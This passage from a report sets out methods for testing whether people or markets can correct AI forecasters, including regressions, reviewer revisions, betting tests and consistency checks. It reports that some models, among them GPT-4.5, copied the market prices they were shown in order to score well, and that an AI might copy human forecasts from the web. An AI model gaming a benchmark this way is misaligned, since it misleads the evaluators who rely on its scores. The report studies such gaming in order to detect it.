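If the AI made these forecasts without seeing the price, showing it the price might remove much of the error. The result would then be weak evidence about whether people could correct a system that already has the price.

The researchers also ran a live test called MarketNightly. Each night from 15 to 21 August 2025, they drew 250 questions at random from about 1,500 open markets and had the AI forecast them without access to prices. On the 64 markets that closed by 26 August, the AI scored 0.100 and the price scored 0.111. Without web search, the AI scored 0.361, which is worse than answering 50% to every question. The researchers reported no blend for these markets, although one might have been informative. If the AI's forecasts differed from the prices as much as they had on the liquid markets, about 40 independent questions would be enough to detect a weight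 of two-thirds on the price.

For the markets still open, the average squared difference between the AI's forecast and the price was 0.052, the square root of which is about 23 percentage points. Although the outcomes were unknown, a disagreement this large means that the AI and the market can't both be efficient relative to each other. The best blend of the two forecasts must put a weight of at least one half on one of them, so it must improve on the other's expected score by at least a quarter of 0.052, or 0.013.

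### What professional forecasters might add

Market prices are human forecasts that are easy to obtain, but they may not reflect everything skilled forecasters know. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), an analysis by the forecasting developer Vaticinus Research, ran encompassing regressions on 25 rounds of ForecastBench. The coefficients for individual AIs were so noisy that when the analysts split the questions into random halves, rankings by coefficient in one half barely matched those in the other. Their reliability was 0.22, compared with 0.87 for rankings by Brier score.

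The analysts therefore pooled the forecasts and measured how much adding them improved the logarithmic score of a model that already included the price. The AIs' forecasts improved the score by about 0.001 per question. Superforecasters' forecasts improved it by about 0.09 on the July 2024 round, the only one with published human forecasts. This is nearly three times the improvement from adding signal B to signal A.

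If the AIs added no information to the market price and the superforecasters added a lot, the superforecasters could probably have corrected any AI that stayed close to the price. That conclusion depends on 23 people and 56 market questions from 2024, and the analysis compared the AIs and the superforecasters with the market, not with each other.

Metaculus has more suitable data, since its Pros and bots answered the same 99 questions in spring 2026 without seeing each other's forecasts. It did not report an encompassing test, but its published scores allow a rough estimate of the best weight to put on the human forecast. If $w$ now denotes that weight, an AI's expected lead over people is $(1-2w)D$, and a similar formula holds approximately for logarithmic scores. The bots would have led by about 1.65 points if they had been efficient, but they trailed by 1.25. This gives a weight of about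 0.9 on the Pros' forecasts, with a standard error of 0.55. The true weight could therefore be zero, meaning the Pros' forecasts would not improve the bots', or one, meaning the bots' forecasts would add nothing to the Pros'.

Metaculus could also use the individual forecasts to estimate separate coefficients, which can reveal corrections that a blend misses. But Paleka and colleagues raised the risk that an AI copies human forecasts from the web. Such an AI could pass an encompassing test on public questions and still fail on an organisation's private questions, where it has no human forecasts to copy.

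### Letting people revise the AI's forecasts

Regressions test whether human forecasts contain useful information, but not whether people can use that information once they see the AI's forecast. To test that, the tester has to show reviewers the AI's forecast, let them change it or leave it alone, and compare the scores of the original and reviewed forecasts when the question resolves.

The reviewer's correction is the revised forecast minus the original. The tester should report the average change in the Brier score and the slope $\lambda$, because together they distinguish several kinds of reviewer:

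| Slope | What the reviewers did | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Moved forecasts the wrong way | Worse |
| 0 to 0.5 | Moved them the right way, but much too far | Worse |
| 0.5 to 1 | Moved them the right way, somewhat too far | Better |
| 1 | Moved them the right distance | Better |
| Above 1 | Moved them the right way, but not far enough | Better |

Reviewers with a slope of 0.3 would make the AI's forecasts worse if the organisation adopted their revisions in full. The AI would still be inefficient relative to an organisation that knew the slope and applied 30% of each revision.

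Byun and Wilder's theory explains why such a record matters. They consider a person who has their own prediction and wants to use an AI's without knowing how good it is. If the person knew how both predictions related to the truth, any new information in the AI's prediction would help. Without that knowledge, an improvement is guaranteed only under much stricter conditions, such as errors that are not positively correlated given the truth. The same mathematics applies when a reviewer of unknown quality corrects an AI. A tester can supply some of the missing knowledge by giving reviewers a practice round and showing them whether their revisions were too large.

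Human revisions can look useful for reasons other than good judgement. Reviewers who work a day after the AI have an extra day of news, so the AI should forecast again when they finish, and the tester should compare their revisions with that later forecast. Repeated runs of the same AI also vary at random. On ForecastBench, averaging ten runs of Bridgewater's system improved its score from 0.118 for a single run to 0.114. A reviewer who only moved unusual answers towards typical ones could produce a similar improvement, so the starting forecast should already be an average of several runs. If the AI is generally overconfident, the tester should also recalibrate its forecasts first, or reviewers may get credit for a correction that a formula could make.

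Seeing the AI's forecast can also make reviewers' own judgements less informative. *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, a 2026 paper on correlated AI forecasting errors, cites research in which people who saw others' predictions became less diverse in their opinions and less accurate as a group. If the reviewers' independent first forecasts predict the AI's errors but their revisions do not, the reviewers had useful information and abandoned it after seeing the AI's forecast.

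The best reviewers may not be the most accurate forecasters. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) combined different AI models' forecasts on Metaculus questions and found that Grok 4 contributed disproportionately because its forecasts were less correlated with those of other leading models. Similarly, a regional specialist with a mediocre overall record could correct an AI more often than a superforecaster who reads the same news as the AI.

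### People with an AI against the AI alone

Most experiments on people and AI test whether the AI improves the people's forecasts. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a preregistered study in which the AI improved them even when the researchers had told it to be overconfident. A test of efficiency needs to compare the assisted forecasts with the AI's own, and there is little evidence on that comparison.

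*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Schoenegger and colleagues that language models became 17% to 28% more accurate when they saw the median human forecast. Those models were clearly inefficient relative to people who knew the median, but they were also far weaker than current systems, which can search for such forecasts themselves.

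*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) is a pilot study that compared people using an AI with the AI alone. Students and other adults from Berkeley forecast live Polymarket questions that settled between November 2025 and January 2026. Each team of three received ten questions from a pool of 30, but its members entered individual forecasts. Some teams had access to one of four AI models, ranging from a small version of Llama 3.1 to Gemini 3 Pro. Ming then sorted the people with an AI by how they had used it.

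| Forecaster | People | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Market price | – | 0.035 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 0.038 |
| AI alone, average of four models | – | 0.055 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| People without an AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| People who used the AI to check their own guess | 9 | 0.317 |

The nine people in the best group scored better than all four models, the best of which scored 0.046. But Ming identified the group afterwards, from how its members had worked, and its lead over the average model was not significant ($p=0.06$). The group's score was also close to the market's, and people who had looked up the price could have done as well without any insight. The 42 people who used an AI averaged about 0.136, much worse than the AI alone and only slightly better than people without one.

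The precision of these results is hard to explain. The 95% interval for people without an AI runs from 0.144 to 0.150, which implies that their individual scores typically differed by only about 0.009. Luck alone should have produced far more variation than that, because people answered different sets of ten questions. Ming describes the findings as preliminary and is preparing a larger preregistered study. Until that study is done, the pilot is mainly a warning that a group average can hide the fact that some reviewers improve the forecasts while others make them much worse.

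Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, found no benefit from human judgement in a tournament about the prospects of new ventures. Combining the best human's predictions with those of the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did not improve on the model alone, and neither did any other human-model pair they examined. They combined the predictions after the fact, and they note that people working with an AI in real time might do better. A fixed combination could also have missed what the humans knew, as averaging did with the two signals.

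None of these studies asked skilled forecasters to revise a leading AI system's forecasts and then compared the accuracy of the revised and original forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute could add this test to the superforecaster round it planned for autumn 2026 by showing participants the AI's forecasts after collecting their own and asking for revisions.

### Corrections found by searching past data

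Anyone with an AI's past forecasts can look for patterns in its errors. For example, it may have been too confident about court rulings or too slow to react to opinion polls. Some of these patterns will be due to chance, and the more patterns a tester looks for, the more of these they will find.

Suppose a tester tries 100 useless corrections on 300 past questions, choosing the size of each correction that gives the best score on those questions. The most successful correction will typically appear to improve the Brier score by about 0.004, four times the real gain that blending produced in the two-signal example. On new questions, it would worsen the score by about the same amount.

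When many possible corrections are tested, some can look useful by chance, as Metaculus's surveys of bot developers illustrate. In the autumn 2025 survey, the feature most closely associated with success among winning bots was a limit on how extreme their forecasts could be ($r=0.48$, $p=0.005$), which looks like a useful correction for bots without one. In spring 2026, Metaculus tested 33 features and found four with p-values below 0.05, when chance alone would produce one or two. None remained significant after it adjusted for the number of tests. If the autumn survey tested as many features, its result would not have passed either, because a simple adjustment for 33 tests requires a p-value below about 0.0015.

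Stock-market research shows how much a correction's benefit can shrink on new data. In 2016, David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff examined 97 variables that academic studies had found to predict share returns. Profits from trading on them were 26% lower in the period after the original studies' data ended, and 58% lower after publication. The 26% decline is an upper limit on how much of the original profit came from searching the data. McLean and Pontiff attributed the further decline to investors who read the research and traded on it.

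A correction to an AI's forecasts can become less effective because the pattern behind it was partly chance, or because the developer learned about the pattern and fixed the AI. If the correction fails on new questions while the AI is unchanged, the pattern was probably never real, or at least not as large as it first seemed. If it fails only after an update, the earlier version may well have been inefficient, and the new one may have other errors. To distinguish these cases, the tester should keep running the old version during the test, if the developer allows it.

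To confirm a correction, the tester has to write down the exact rule, including its size and the questions it applies to, and then apply it unchanged to questions that nobody has yet answered. The record should also list every correction the tester tried. Holding back some of the old questions is a weaker check, because one election or war may have affected both those questions and the rest, and because people who remember the outcomes may choose rules that fit them. The new sample should be large enough to detect a smaller effect than the original estimate. If the slope falls by 26%, as the profits did before publication, detecting it takes about 1.8 times as many questions as the original estimate suggests.

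The tester should also use fresh questions to retest any human reviewers who seem skilled at revising the AI's forecasts. Among 40 people without that skill, one or two may seem to have it by luck.

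## Testing against market prices and by betting

A prediction market's price is a human forecast that anyone can look up, so it is convenient to test an AI against. If the AI beats the price, the market is inefficient relative to the AI. The AI is inefficient relative to the market if the price can improve the AI's forecasts, which can be true even when the AI beats the price. On the liquid markets that Bridgewater's researchers studied, for example, the best blend gave weight to both the AI and the price.

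### Copying the price

An AI that copies the current market price looks efficient relative to the market without having any skill. Its forecasts don't beat the price, but the price can't improve them either. Blending the price $m$ into the AI's forecast $p$ with weight $w$ changes the forecast by $w(m-p)$, which is zero when $m = p$.

Suppose the traders hold only signal B from the earlier example, so the price is 60 or 40 cents, and an AI copies the price. The AI's Brier score is 0.24, and blending its forecast with the price can't improve that score. But a person who also holds signal A could bring the score down to 0.15. Passing a test against the price is therefore no evidence that the AI is efficient relative to people who know things the traders don't.

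Comparing the AI's accuracy with the market price's exposes copying. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov define an Alpha Score as the price's Brier score minus the AI's, so an AI that copies the price scores exactly zero. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* points out that this score produces the same ranking as the ordinary Brier score when everyone answers the same questions. The Alpha Score also shows readers which forecasters added something to the price.

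GPT-4.5 shows why that matters. In October 2025 it was the best AI model on ForecastBench's market questions, ahead of several newer models. Its forecasts had the 0.994 correlation with the shown prices mentioned earlier, and the median gap between forecast and price was only half a percentage point. Bastani and colleagues concluded that it and several other models were simply copying the prices. The copying also hid some of the progress in AI forecasting. The best scores on market questions improved by 0.015 a year when models saw prices, and by 0.036 a year when they didn't.

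Copying the current market price would have scored better than copying the shown price, which was about ten days old. Dominus compared the shown price with the price on the day forecasts were due, using 3,175 settled questions. The shown price had a Brier score of 0.0843, and the later price had 0.0767. Looking up the current price therefore improved the score by 0.0076, about three-quarters of what signal B added in the example.

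A forecast can be close to the market price without being copied from it. Dominus found that one anonymous system near the top of the leaderboard was within half a percentage point of the market price on 67% of questions. But about half of ForecastBench's market questions have prices within five points of 0% or 100%, where two independent forecasters would often agree that closely. A tester who controls the AI's instructions can run a better check by randomly raising or lowering the price shown to the AI and measuring how much the forecast moves with it. This check requires that the AI have no web access, because it could otherwise find the real price.

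### The shown-price baseline on ForecastBench

Of the 527 ForecastBench entries that Dominus tested in August 2026, 442 were significantly worse than the market price, and none was better. The test used the later price, which ForecastBench didn't show to anyone, although Dominus describes the 442 as losing to the price they were shown.

The difference matters because an entry that copied the shown price on every question would score 0.0076 worse than the later price on average. If the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.065, as they did for the superforecasters, such an entry would probably look significantly worse after about 280 questions. Some of the 442 entries may therefore have matched or beaten the price they were shown.

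Dominus also calculated what copying would score on ForecastBench's Brier Index, where higher is better. The Brier scores in the table are adjusted for difficulty, and those for ForecastBench's own models are approximate because they come from median index values.

| Forecast on market questions | Brier Index | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 51.5 | 0.235 |
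| The same models, with the shown price | 68.1 | 0.102 |
| Copy of the shown price | 70.93 | 0.085 |
| Copy of the later price | 72.26 | 0.077 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 | 0.060 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 | 0.055 |

Dominus writes under a pseudonym, but the institute's published method makes it possible to check these figures. Because the later price's Brier score sets a market question's difficulty, copying that price earns the average difficulty, which Dominus took from the institute's daily files as 0.0769. Adding 0.0076 for the older price gives 0.0845. The index formula given earlier, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds introduced in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, turns this into

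$$100\,(1-\sqrt{0.0845}) \approx 70.9.$$

The superforecasters led the later price by 0.0173, and the same formula gives them a score of 75.6, which matches the leaderboard. So the arithmetic is right if Dominus extracted the data correctly. The weakest input is the 0.0076 figure, because it comes from a large pool of questions that AIs answered and may not hold for the 57 settled questions in the superforecasters' score.

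The superforecasters also saw the shown price, and some referred to it in their explanations. Their lead of about 0.025 over copying that price is therefore an estimate of how much they improved on it. Just under a third of that lead could have come from looking up a newer price.

Of the 273 AI entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no better than they would have by copying the market price they were shown. Dominus didn't test whether the differences were statistically significant, so luck may have determined whether some entries beat the price.

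ForecastBench's own models were shown the market price in their instructions, but their Brier score would have been about 0.017 better if they had repeated that price as their forecast. The models were therefore inefficient relative to anyone who could see the price. They had no search tools, so the result can't be applied to a system like Cassi's.

*Frontier LLMs* found no sign that newer models were adding more information to the market price. The amount was already tiny, and between July 2024 and May 2026 it fell slightly, by 0.004 a year on the logarithmic score (95% interval 0.002 to 0.008). Systems that could do their own research seemed to add a little more, but the analysts call that result fragile.

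### The Financial Times test

The Financial Times compared how accurately an AI forecasting system, the market and superforecasters predicted the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. Good Judgment, which supplied the superforecasts, describes the test as a backtest that started with the November 2024 meeting and included controls for the AI's knowledge cutoff. The AI matched the market's accuracy.

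The AI's explanations suggest that the reason was its reliance on market sources. For the April 2026 meeting it wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers", and before the September 2025 meeting it listed two market sources as its starting point. The newspaper concluded that the system couldn't yet tell where the market was wrong.

An AI that relies on the market price will usually pass a test of whether the price can improve its forecasts. It would still be inefficient relative to superforecasters if they could beat the market, and there is some evidence that they can. According to Good Judgment's *Alternative data*, the Financial Times calculated in an earlier article that superforecasters were 30% more accurate on average than futures prices in forecasting the Fed's decisions in 2024–2025.

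The main weakness of the Financial Times backtest is that it covers few decisions. The Fed normally sets interest rates eight times a year, so there were only about 14 meetings between November 2024 and the middle of 2026, and one surprise can determine who wins. Fortune (2026) reports that Kalshi had a perfect record on Fed decisions in one working paper, but that much of its advantage over other forecasters came from a single meeting. In September 2024, Kalshi gave more weight to a half-point cut, while the other forecasters were divided. The backtest doesn't include that meeting because it began with the next one.

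Good Judgment also highlights the Fed's September 2025 meeting, for which superforecasters gave a rate cut a 100% chance and the market's estimate was in the low 90s. The Fed cut rates, so the superforecasters got the better score. But if 92% was the right probability, a forecaster who said 100% would still have beaten the market 92% of the time.

### When a price is not a probability

An AI can beat a market price without forecasting better than the traders, because prices differ from the traders' probability estimates for several reasons.

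Fees and the gap between buying and selling prices are the simplest reasons that market prices differ from probabilities. If a "yes" contract costs 62 cents and a "no" contract costs 41 cents, the two prices add up to $1.03. Yang and colleagues rescale such prices to add up to one, which gives "yes" a probability of about 60%. In a thinly traded market, the last trade may be days old. If the best offer to buy is 40 cents and the best offer to sell is 50 cents, the market is compatible with any probability between 40% and 50%, because nobody could expect to profit by trading at those prices.

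Long-dated contracts also tie up money. Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening in the next two years, and traders could earn 4% a year elsewhere. A "no" contract is then worth only $0.99/1.04^2$, or about 92 cents. The "yes" contract can therefore stay at about 8 cents, eight times the real chance, and traders have no good reason to bet against it. The problem largely disappears if the platform pays interest on the money traders have committed.

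Prices can include a risk premium too. A contract that pays out in a recession is a form of insurance, so people may pay more for it than the chance of a recession would justify. If a dollar is worth 1.2 times as much to traders in a recession, and the chance of one is 20%, the price is

$$\frac{1.2 \times 0.2}{1.2 \times 0.2 + 0.8} \approx 0.23.$$

Finally, bettors tend to overpay for unlikely outcomes, a pattern known from horse racing as the favourite–long-shot bias. If contracts that cost 5 cents pay out only 3% of the time, a rule that lowers every small probability will be more accurate than the price, even though it uses no information about the individual questions. An AI that copies the price will have the same bias, so anyone who knows about the bias can predict the direction of the AI's errors.

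A test of whether an AI forecasts better than traders should use heavily traded contracts that settle soon, with prices recalibrated using data from earlier markets. These precautions matter less when testing whether the price can improve the AI's forecasts. If adding the price makes the AI's forecasts of later outcomes more accurate, the AI was missing something useful, even if fees or risk premia distorted the price.

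### Profits as evidence

Trading profits are a popular measure of an AI's forecasting ability, but they also depend on other factors. Prophet Arena calculates what each model would have earned by betting on its forecasts, and Yang and colleagues describe the returns as promising. Yet GPT-5's Brier score was only 0.003 better than the market's. The benchmark also uses quoted prices, so it is unclear how many contracts anyone could have bought at those prices.

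Returns can be large even when the difference in accuracy is tiny. If a contract costs 2 cents and the event has a 4% chance, buying it doubles your money on average, although correcting the price would improve the Brier score by only 0.0004. Luck also has a large effect on returns from such bets. Someone who bets a dollar on each of 100 independent events priced at 2 cents has about a 14% chance of at least doubling their money even if every price is right. Prophet Arena's 1,367 events contain 72,136 contracts, or about 53 per event, which means that many of its bets depend on the same event.

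A good forecaster can also lose money. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov cite Prediction Arena, an experiment in which six leading AI models traded with real money for 57 days. All six lost between 16% and 30.8% on Kalshi, while their losses on Polymarket averaged only 1.1%. The models were presumably not much worse at forecasting on Kalshi than on Polymarket, so something else about the trading must explain much of the difference.

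FutureSearch has had better results. Hindustan Times reported in September 2026 that the company had made 6% since June on a $100,000 Kalshi portfolio by betting where its AI's forecasts differed from market prices. Luck could easily explain a gain that size. If the company had put $1,000 on each of 100 independent contracts at 50 cents, the standard deviation of its return would have been 10%. The newspaper doesn't report how many bets the company made or how correlated their outcomes were.

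Theo Summer, a co-founder of Preseen, used AI tools to turn $35 into $1.9 million on Kalshi in seven months, according to The Straits Times. Hindustan Times gives the total as $1.94 million and calls it the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. That is about 55,000 times the original stake.

Luck is a much less likely explanation here. Bets at correct prices leave a trader's expected wealth unchanged, so somebody who starts with $35 and adds nothing has at most a 1 in 55,000 chance of ever reaching that total. But newspapers reported on this trader because he did so well. If a million people had bet equally boldly at correct prices, up to 18 of them could have done the same by chance. Few traders bet that boldly, so selection probably isn't the whole explanation. A list of his bets would settle the matter, because a long series of modest wins would be far stronger evidence against luck than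 a few bets of everything he had.

Even if the profit came from skill, the skill may have been something other than forecasting, such as speed. Suppose a contract trades at 50 cents when news arrives that raises the chance to 90%. The first trader to read the news can make 40 cents, although everyone else would reach the same estimate a minute later. Astral Codex Ten suggests that AIs profit partly because they can examine hundreds of markets a week, while a person may need hours to find and analyse one worth betting on.

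Another alternative is market-making, which means offering to buy and sell the same contract at slightly different prices. A trader who buys at 48 cents and sells at 52 cents makes 4 cents without knowing how likely the event is. The main skill is avoiding trades with people who know more.

Market size also matters. Summer told Astral Codex Ten's author that he couldn't repeat the feat because his AI had already taken most of the easy money on Kalshi, and others with similar AIs were now competing for the rest. This is consistent with the AI having found many small, neglected markets. His success is evidence that the prices he bet against were inefficient relative to him and his AI, but not that the AI could beat a heavily traded market.

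A tester with the trading records can distinguish between some of these explanations by recalculating the profits as if each purchase had been made at the market price an hour later. If the profits disappear, that suggests they came from trading quickly, while any that remain suggest lasting errors in the market price. The tester should also count market-making trades separately and include every account the developer ran, not just the most successful.

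Any profit that survives these checks shows that the market was inefficient relative to the trader. This does not test whether people could have corrected the AI's own forecasts.

### Letting people bet against the AI

A tester can check the AI's efficiency by letting people bet against its probabilities. If the AI gives an event an 80% chance, it has to sell a $1 contract on the event for 80 cents and a $1 contract against it for 20 cents. Play money is enough. There are no fees or risk premia, and the bettor can always trade at the stated price.

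A bettor who believes the chance is $r$ when the AI says $p$ gets the fastest long-run growth by betting so that their money is multiplied by $r/p$ if the event happens and by $(1-r)/(1-p)$ if it doesn't. In the example with two signals, a person who knows both would bet like this when the AI says 80%:

| True chance | Bet | If the event happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Half of the money on "yes" | × 1.125 | × 0.5 |
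| 70% | One-eighth of the money on "no" | × 0.875 | × 1.5 |

If 80% were correct given everything the bettor knows, either bet would break even on average, as the earlier calculation with two forecasters showed. Nobody can expect to make money against an efficient AI, however they bet.

In the example, the AI isn't efficient, and the logarithm of the bettor's money grows by about 0.032 per bet. At that rate, the bettor needs about 92 bets to multiply the stake by 20, the same number as the questions in the earlier comparison of logarithmic scores.

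In *Testing by Betting*, Glenn Shafer (2021) proposed measuring the evidence against a hypothesis as the factor by which a bettor multiplies their stake. He also showed that every such bet implies a rival probability. For example, somebody who accepts the payoffs in the table's first row is in effect claiming that the chance is 90%.

By the same measure, a single success proves little. A superforecaster who was certain of the September 2025 rate cut and bet everything at a market price of 92 cents would have multiplied their money by only 1.09. Reaching a factor of 20 would take 36 such wins in a row.

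### Stopping at any time

With an ordinary significance test, a tester who keeps checking the results and stops when they look significant will produce too many false alarms. Ten evenly spaced checks at the 5% level raise the chance of a false alarm to about 19%. Betting avoids this problem because of a result that the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939. If a bettor starts with 1 unit, can't go into debt and makes only fair bets, then

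$$P(\text{the bettor's money ever reaches } 20) \le \frac{1}{20}.$$

If the AI is efficient, the bets are fair, so they can't raise the bettor's expected amount above the starting stake of 1. A bettor who stops on reaching 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of getting there, since a higher chance would put the expected amount above 1. This lets the tester check after every question and reject efficiency at the 5% level as soon as the stake has grown twentyfold.

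This freedom requires few extra questions in the example. The person with both signals needs about 140 bets to have an 80% chance of reaching 20, compared with the 120 questions that the earlier test of direction needed with a fixed sample.

A bettor's failure to make money doesn't show that the AI is efficient, because the bettor may have bet too much. Suppose the person in the example always knows which way the AI is wrong but thinks the error is 0.17 instead of 0.1. Their money barely grows, even though using their revised forecasts would improve the AI's Brier score. Splitting the stake between larger and smaller versions of the same bets protects against this.

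Dividing the stake also solves the problem of testing many people. If ten people each start with a tenth of the stake, the test should use their combined money. If only one of them succeeds, that person must multiply their share by 200 to bring the total to 20, which takes about 163 bets at the growth rate in the example. Picking the most successful bettor afterwards and ignoring the other nine would invalidate the test.

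### Bets that settle together

Ville's inequality doesn't require independent questions, but the 5% limit can fail when many related forecasts are open at once.

Take the earlier example of policy decisions that each have an 80% chance if one party wins an election and a 60% chance if its rival does. The AI correctly gives each of 200 decisions a 70% chance before the election. A bettor who uses 60% for all of them has no special knowledge. But if the rival wins and 120 decisions go ahead, multiplying the 200 results gives

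$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.7}\right)^{120}\left(\frac{0.4}{0.3}\right)^{80} \approx 91.$$

One election would make the AI appear to have failed decisively. A bettor with real money couldn't have produced this result, because they would have had to reinvest winnings before receiving them. Dividing their money equally among the 200 bets would have earned them about 5% if the rival won and lost them about 5% if the rival lost.

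The tester should therefore let people reinvest only money from settled bets, and count open bets as lost until they settle. The AI also has to update its forecast immediately before each bet, or people could profit from news it hasn't seen.

A prize for whoever ends with the most money encourages bettors to gamble recklessly. Paying them according to the logarithm of their final money removes that incentive, because $\ln(r/p)$ is the bettor's logarithmic score minus the AI's. Each bettor then does best, on average, by betting according to the probabilities they believe.

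### Testing whether revisions improve the score

An organisation may care more about whether human revisions improve the AI's probabilities than about whether those probabilities are exactly right. *Valid Sequential Inference on Probability Forecast Performance* (Alexander Henzi and Johanna Ziegel, 2022) presents betting tests for this purpose. The bets pay out according to the difference between the original and revised forecasts' scores, so the bettor can expect to gain only if the revised forecast is better.

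It is harder to show that the reviewer's revision improves the expected Brier score. If the AI's forecast is 80% and the reviewer's is 90%, the revision improves the score only if the true chance is above 85%. The bettor therefore has to refute 85% instead of 80%. With a true chance of 90%, the gap to detect shrinks from 10 percentage points to 5, and the average number of bets needed in the example rises from about 92 to about 350.

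The test's hypothesis is that the AI's forecast is at least as good as the reviewer's revision on every question, given what was known at the time. A reviewer could refute this by doing better during one unusual month, even if their revisions made the forecasts worse over the whole year. In *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, Yo Joong Choe and Aaditya Ramdas instead estimate the average difference in scores so far. Their method produces a confidence interval after every question, and with 95% probability all of these intervals contain the true average difference up to that point. They applied it to forecasts of baseball and the weather.

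The average is usually more useful to an organisation deciding whether to keep paying reviewers. The organisation could continue the test until the whole interval is either above or below the improvement that would justify the cost, without having to choose the number of questions in advance.

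## Testing forecasts whose outcomes are far off or never observed

An organisation that asks an AI for forecasts about 2040 has to decide whether to trust them before the outcomes are known. If it asks what difference a policy would make, the outcome can never be fully observed, because nobody can see the same world both with and without the policy. A tester can still check whether the AI's forecasts are consistent with each other and whether people can predict how it will revise them, or score the AI on simulated or historical outcomes instead. Failing such a test may mean that the AI is inefficient, but an AI may still make errors that people can predict even if it passes.

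### Forecasts that contradict one another

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes checking a model's answers for contradictions when people can no longer judge whether those answers are correct. For example, GPT-4 forecast that some sports records would get worse over time, which is impossible.

Anyone who can bet against contradictory forecasts can make a sure profit. Suppose an AI forecasts a 50% chance that a party wins an election, a 40% chance of a crash if it wins, and a 10% chance of both. The first two forecasts imply that the last should be 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%. If the AI must trade $1 contracts at its own probabilities, a bettor can guarantee a profit by combining three trades. The table shows the profit in cents.

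| Trade | Party wins, crash | Party wins, no crash | Party loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy "both happen" for 10 cents | +90 | −10 | −10 |
| Sell "crash if the party wins" for 40 cents, refunded if it loses | −60 | +40 | 0 |
| Sell 0.4 of a contract on the party winning, at 50 cents per contract | −20 | −20 | +20 |
| Total | +10 | +10 | +10 |

The bettor doesn't need to know anything about elections or crashes. The profit proves that at least one of the three probabilities is wrong, but not which one.

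Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned ten rules of this kind into tests. They measured a contradiction by how much a repaired set of forecasts is certain to beat the original in total logarithmic score, whatever happens. If an AI gives an event probability $p$ and its opposite probability $r$, this guaranteed gain is

$$-2\ln\left(\sqrt{p(1-r)}+\sqrt{(1-p)r}\right).$$

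Probabilities of 50% and 60% miss the required total of 100% by ten points and give a gain of about 0.01, which the researchers used as the threshold for a violation. Probabilities of 89% and 1% miss the total by the same amount but give a gain of about 0.057, because the logarithmic score penalizes errors near 0% and 100% more heavily.

The researchers tested forecasters built on eight models from 2024. One of them, OpenAI's o1-mini, crossed the threshold on 58% of the pairs made from questions on forecasting platforms. The table shows how strongly violations correlated with later Brier scores. A positive correlation means less consistent forecasters were less accurate.

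| Measure | Platform questions | Questions written from news |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional check, as in the election example | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Error rate on a general-knowledge exam | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The exam predicted accuracy nearly as well as the ten checks combined, so part of the correlation probably exists because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. A second measure of violations predicted accuracy better, with combined correlations of 0.85 and 0.66. The study covered few forecasters, and Paleka and colleagues caution that the pattern may not hold for later forecasters.

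Some apparent contradictions have innocent causes. "The Democrat wins" and "the Republican wins" are not exact opposites if an independent could win. An AI's answers also vary from run to run, so the tester should average several runs before looking for contradictions.

Repairing contradictions did not reliably make forecasts more accurate in the 2024 study. The guaranteed gain is small and applies only to the average score across the related questions. If an AI gives an event 50% and its opposite 60%, the repaired forecast for the event is 45%, which improves the average Brier score on the pair by 0.0025. If the AI usually forecasts more accurately with the original wording than with the reversed one, the repair can make the original forecast worse.

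According to FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves*, leading AI agents now rarely fail simple logical checks, so the company also looks for forecasts that are implausible together. For example, an AI might give an 8% chance that Russia invades a European country other than Ukraine, and a 7% chance that it invades Austria. These forecasts obey the laws of probability, but they imply that if Russia did invade another European country, there would be about an 88% chance that it invaded Austria.

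FutureSearch had a language model review nine agents' forecasts on 1,430 settled questions and change those that clashed. The agents whose forecasts it changed least tended to be the most accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.85. The changes improved all nine agents' Brier scores, by between 0.0003 and 0.0031, and four of the gains were significant.

FutureSearch, which sells forecasts, ran this backtest itself. The reviewing model is itself a forecaster, so the size of its changes partly measures how far an agent's forecasts were from its own. With only nine agents, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.97. Still, the significant gains suggest that four of the agents were inefficient relative to anyone using this reviewing step.

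FutureSearch calls consistency the best available signal for forecasts too long-range to grade, but its questions resolved within weeks or months. Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 consistency checks on questions that resolve in 2028. The outcomes will show whether consistency predicts accuracy over about four years.

Even perfect consistency would not establish efficiency. In the example with two signals, the AI that knows only signal A can pass every check, because all its forecasts follow from a single coherent set of probabilities, but a person with signal B can still correct it. An AI that wrongly expects technology to stagnate could give consistent forecasts for 2040, every one of which is too low.

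### Predictable revisions

If people expect an AI to raise its forecast from 30% to 40% next month, then the news that would justify the increase is already available, and 30% is too low today. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, turned this idea into a test. Let $r_t = p_t-p_{t-1}$ be the change in the forecast of one event between two dates. The tester fits

$$r_t = a + b\,r_{t-1} + u_t$$

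and checks whether $a$ and $b$ are zero. If $b=0.3$, a rise of ten points is on average followed by another rise of three, so people could improve the forecast by adding those three points immediately. Nordhaus examined forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and found positively correlated revisions in 50 of 51 tests. These forecasters were reacting to news too slowly.

The test needs a series of revisions but no outcomes, so a tester could apply it to a year of monthly forecasts about 2040. *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* (1997) shows how to combine revisions across several events when each event has only a few. The tester has to treat revisions caused by the same news as related.

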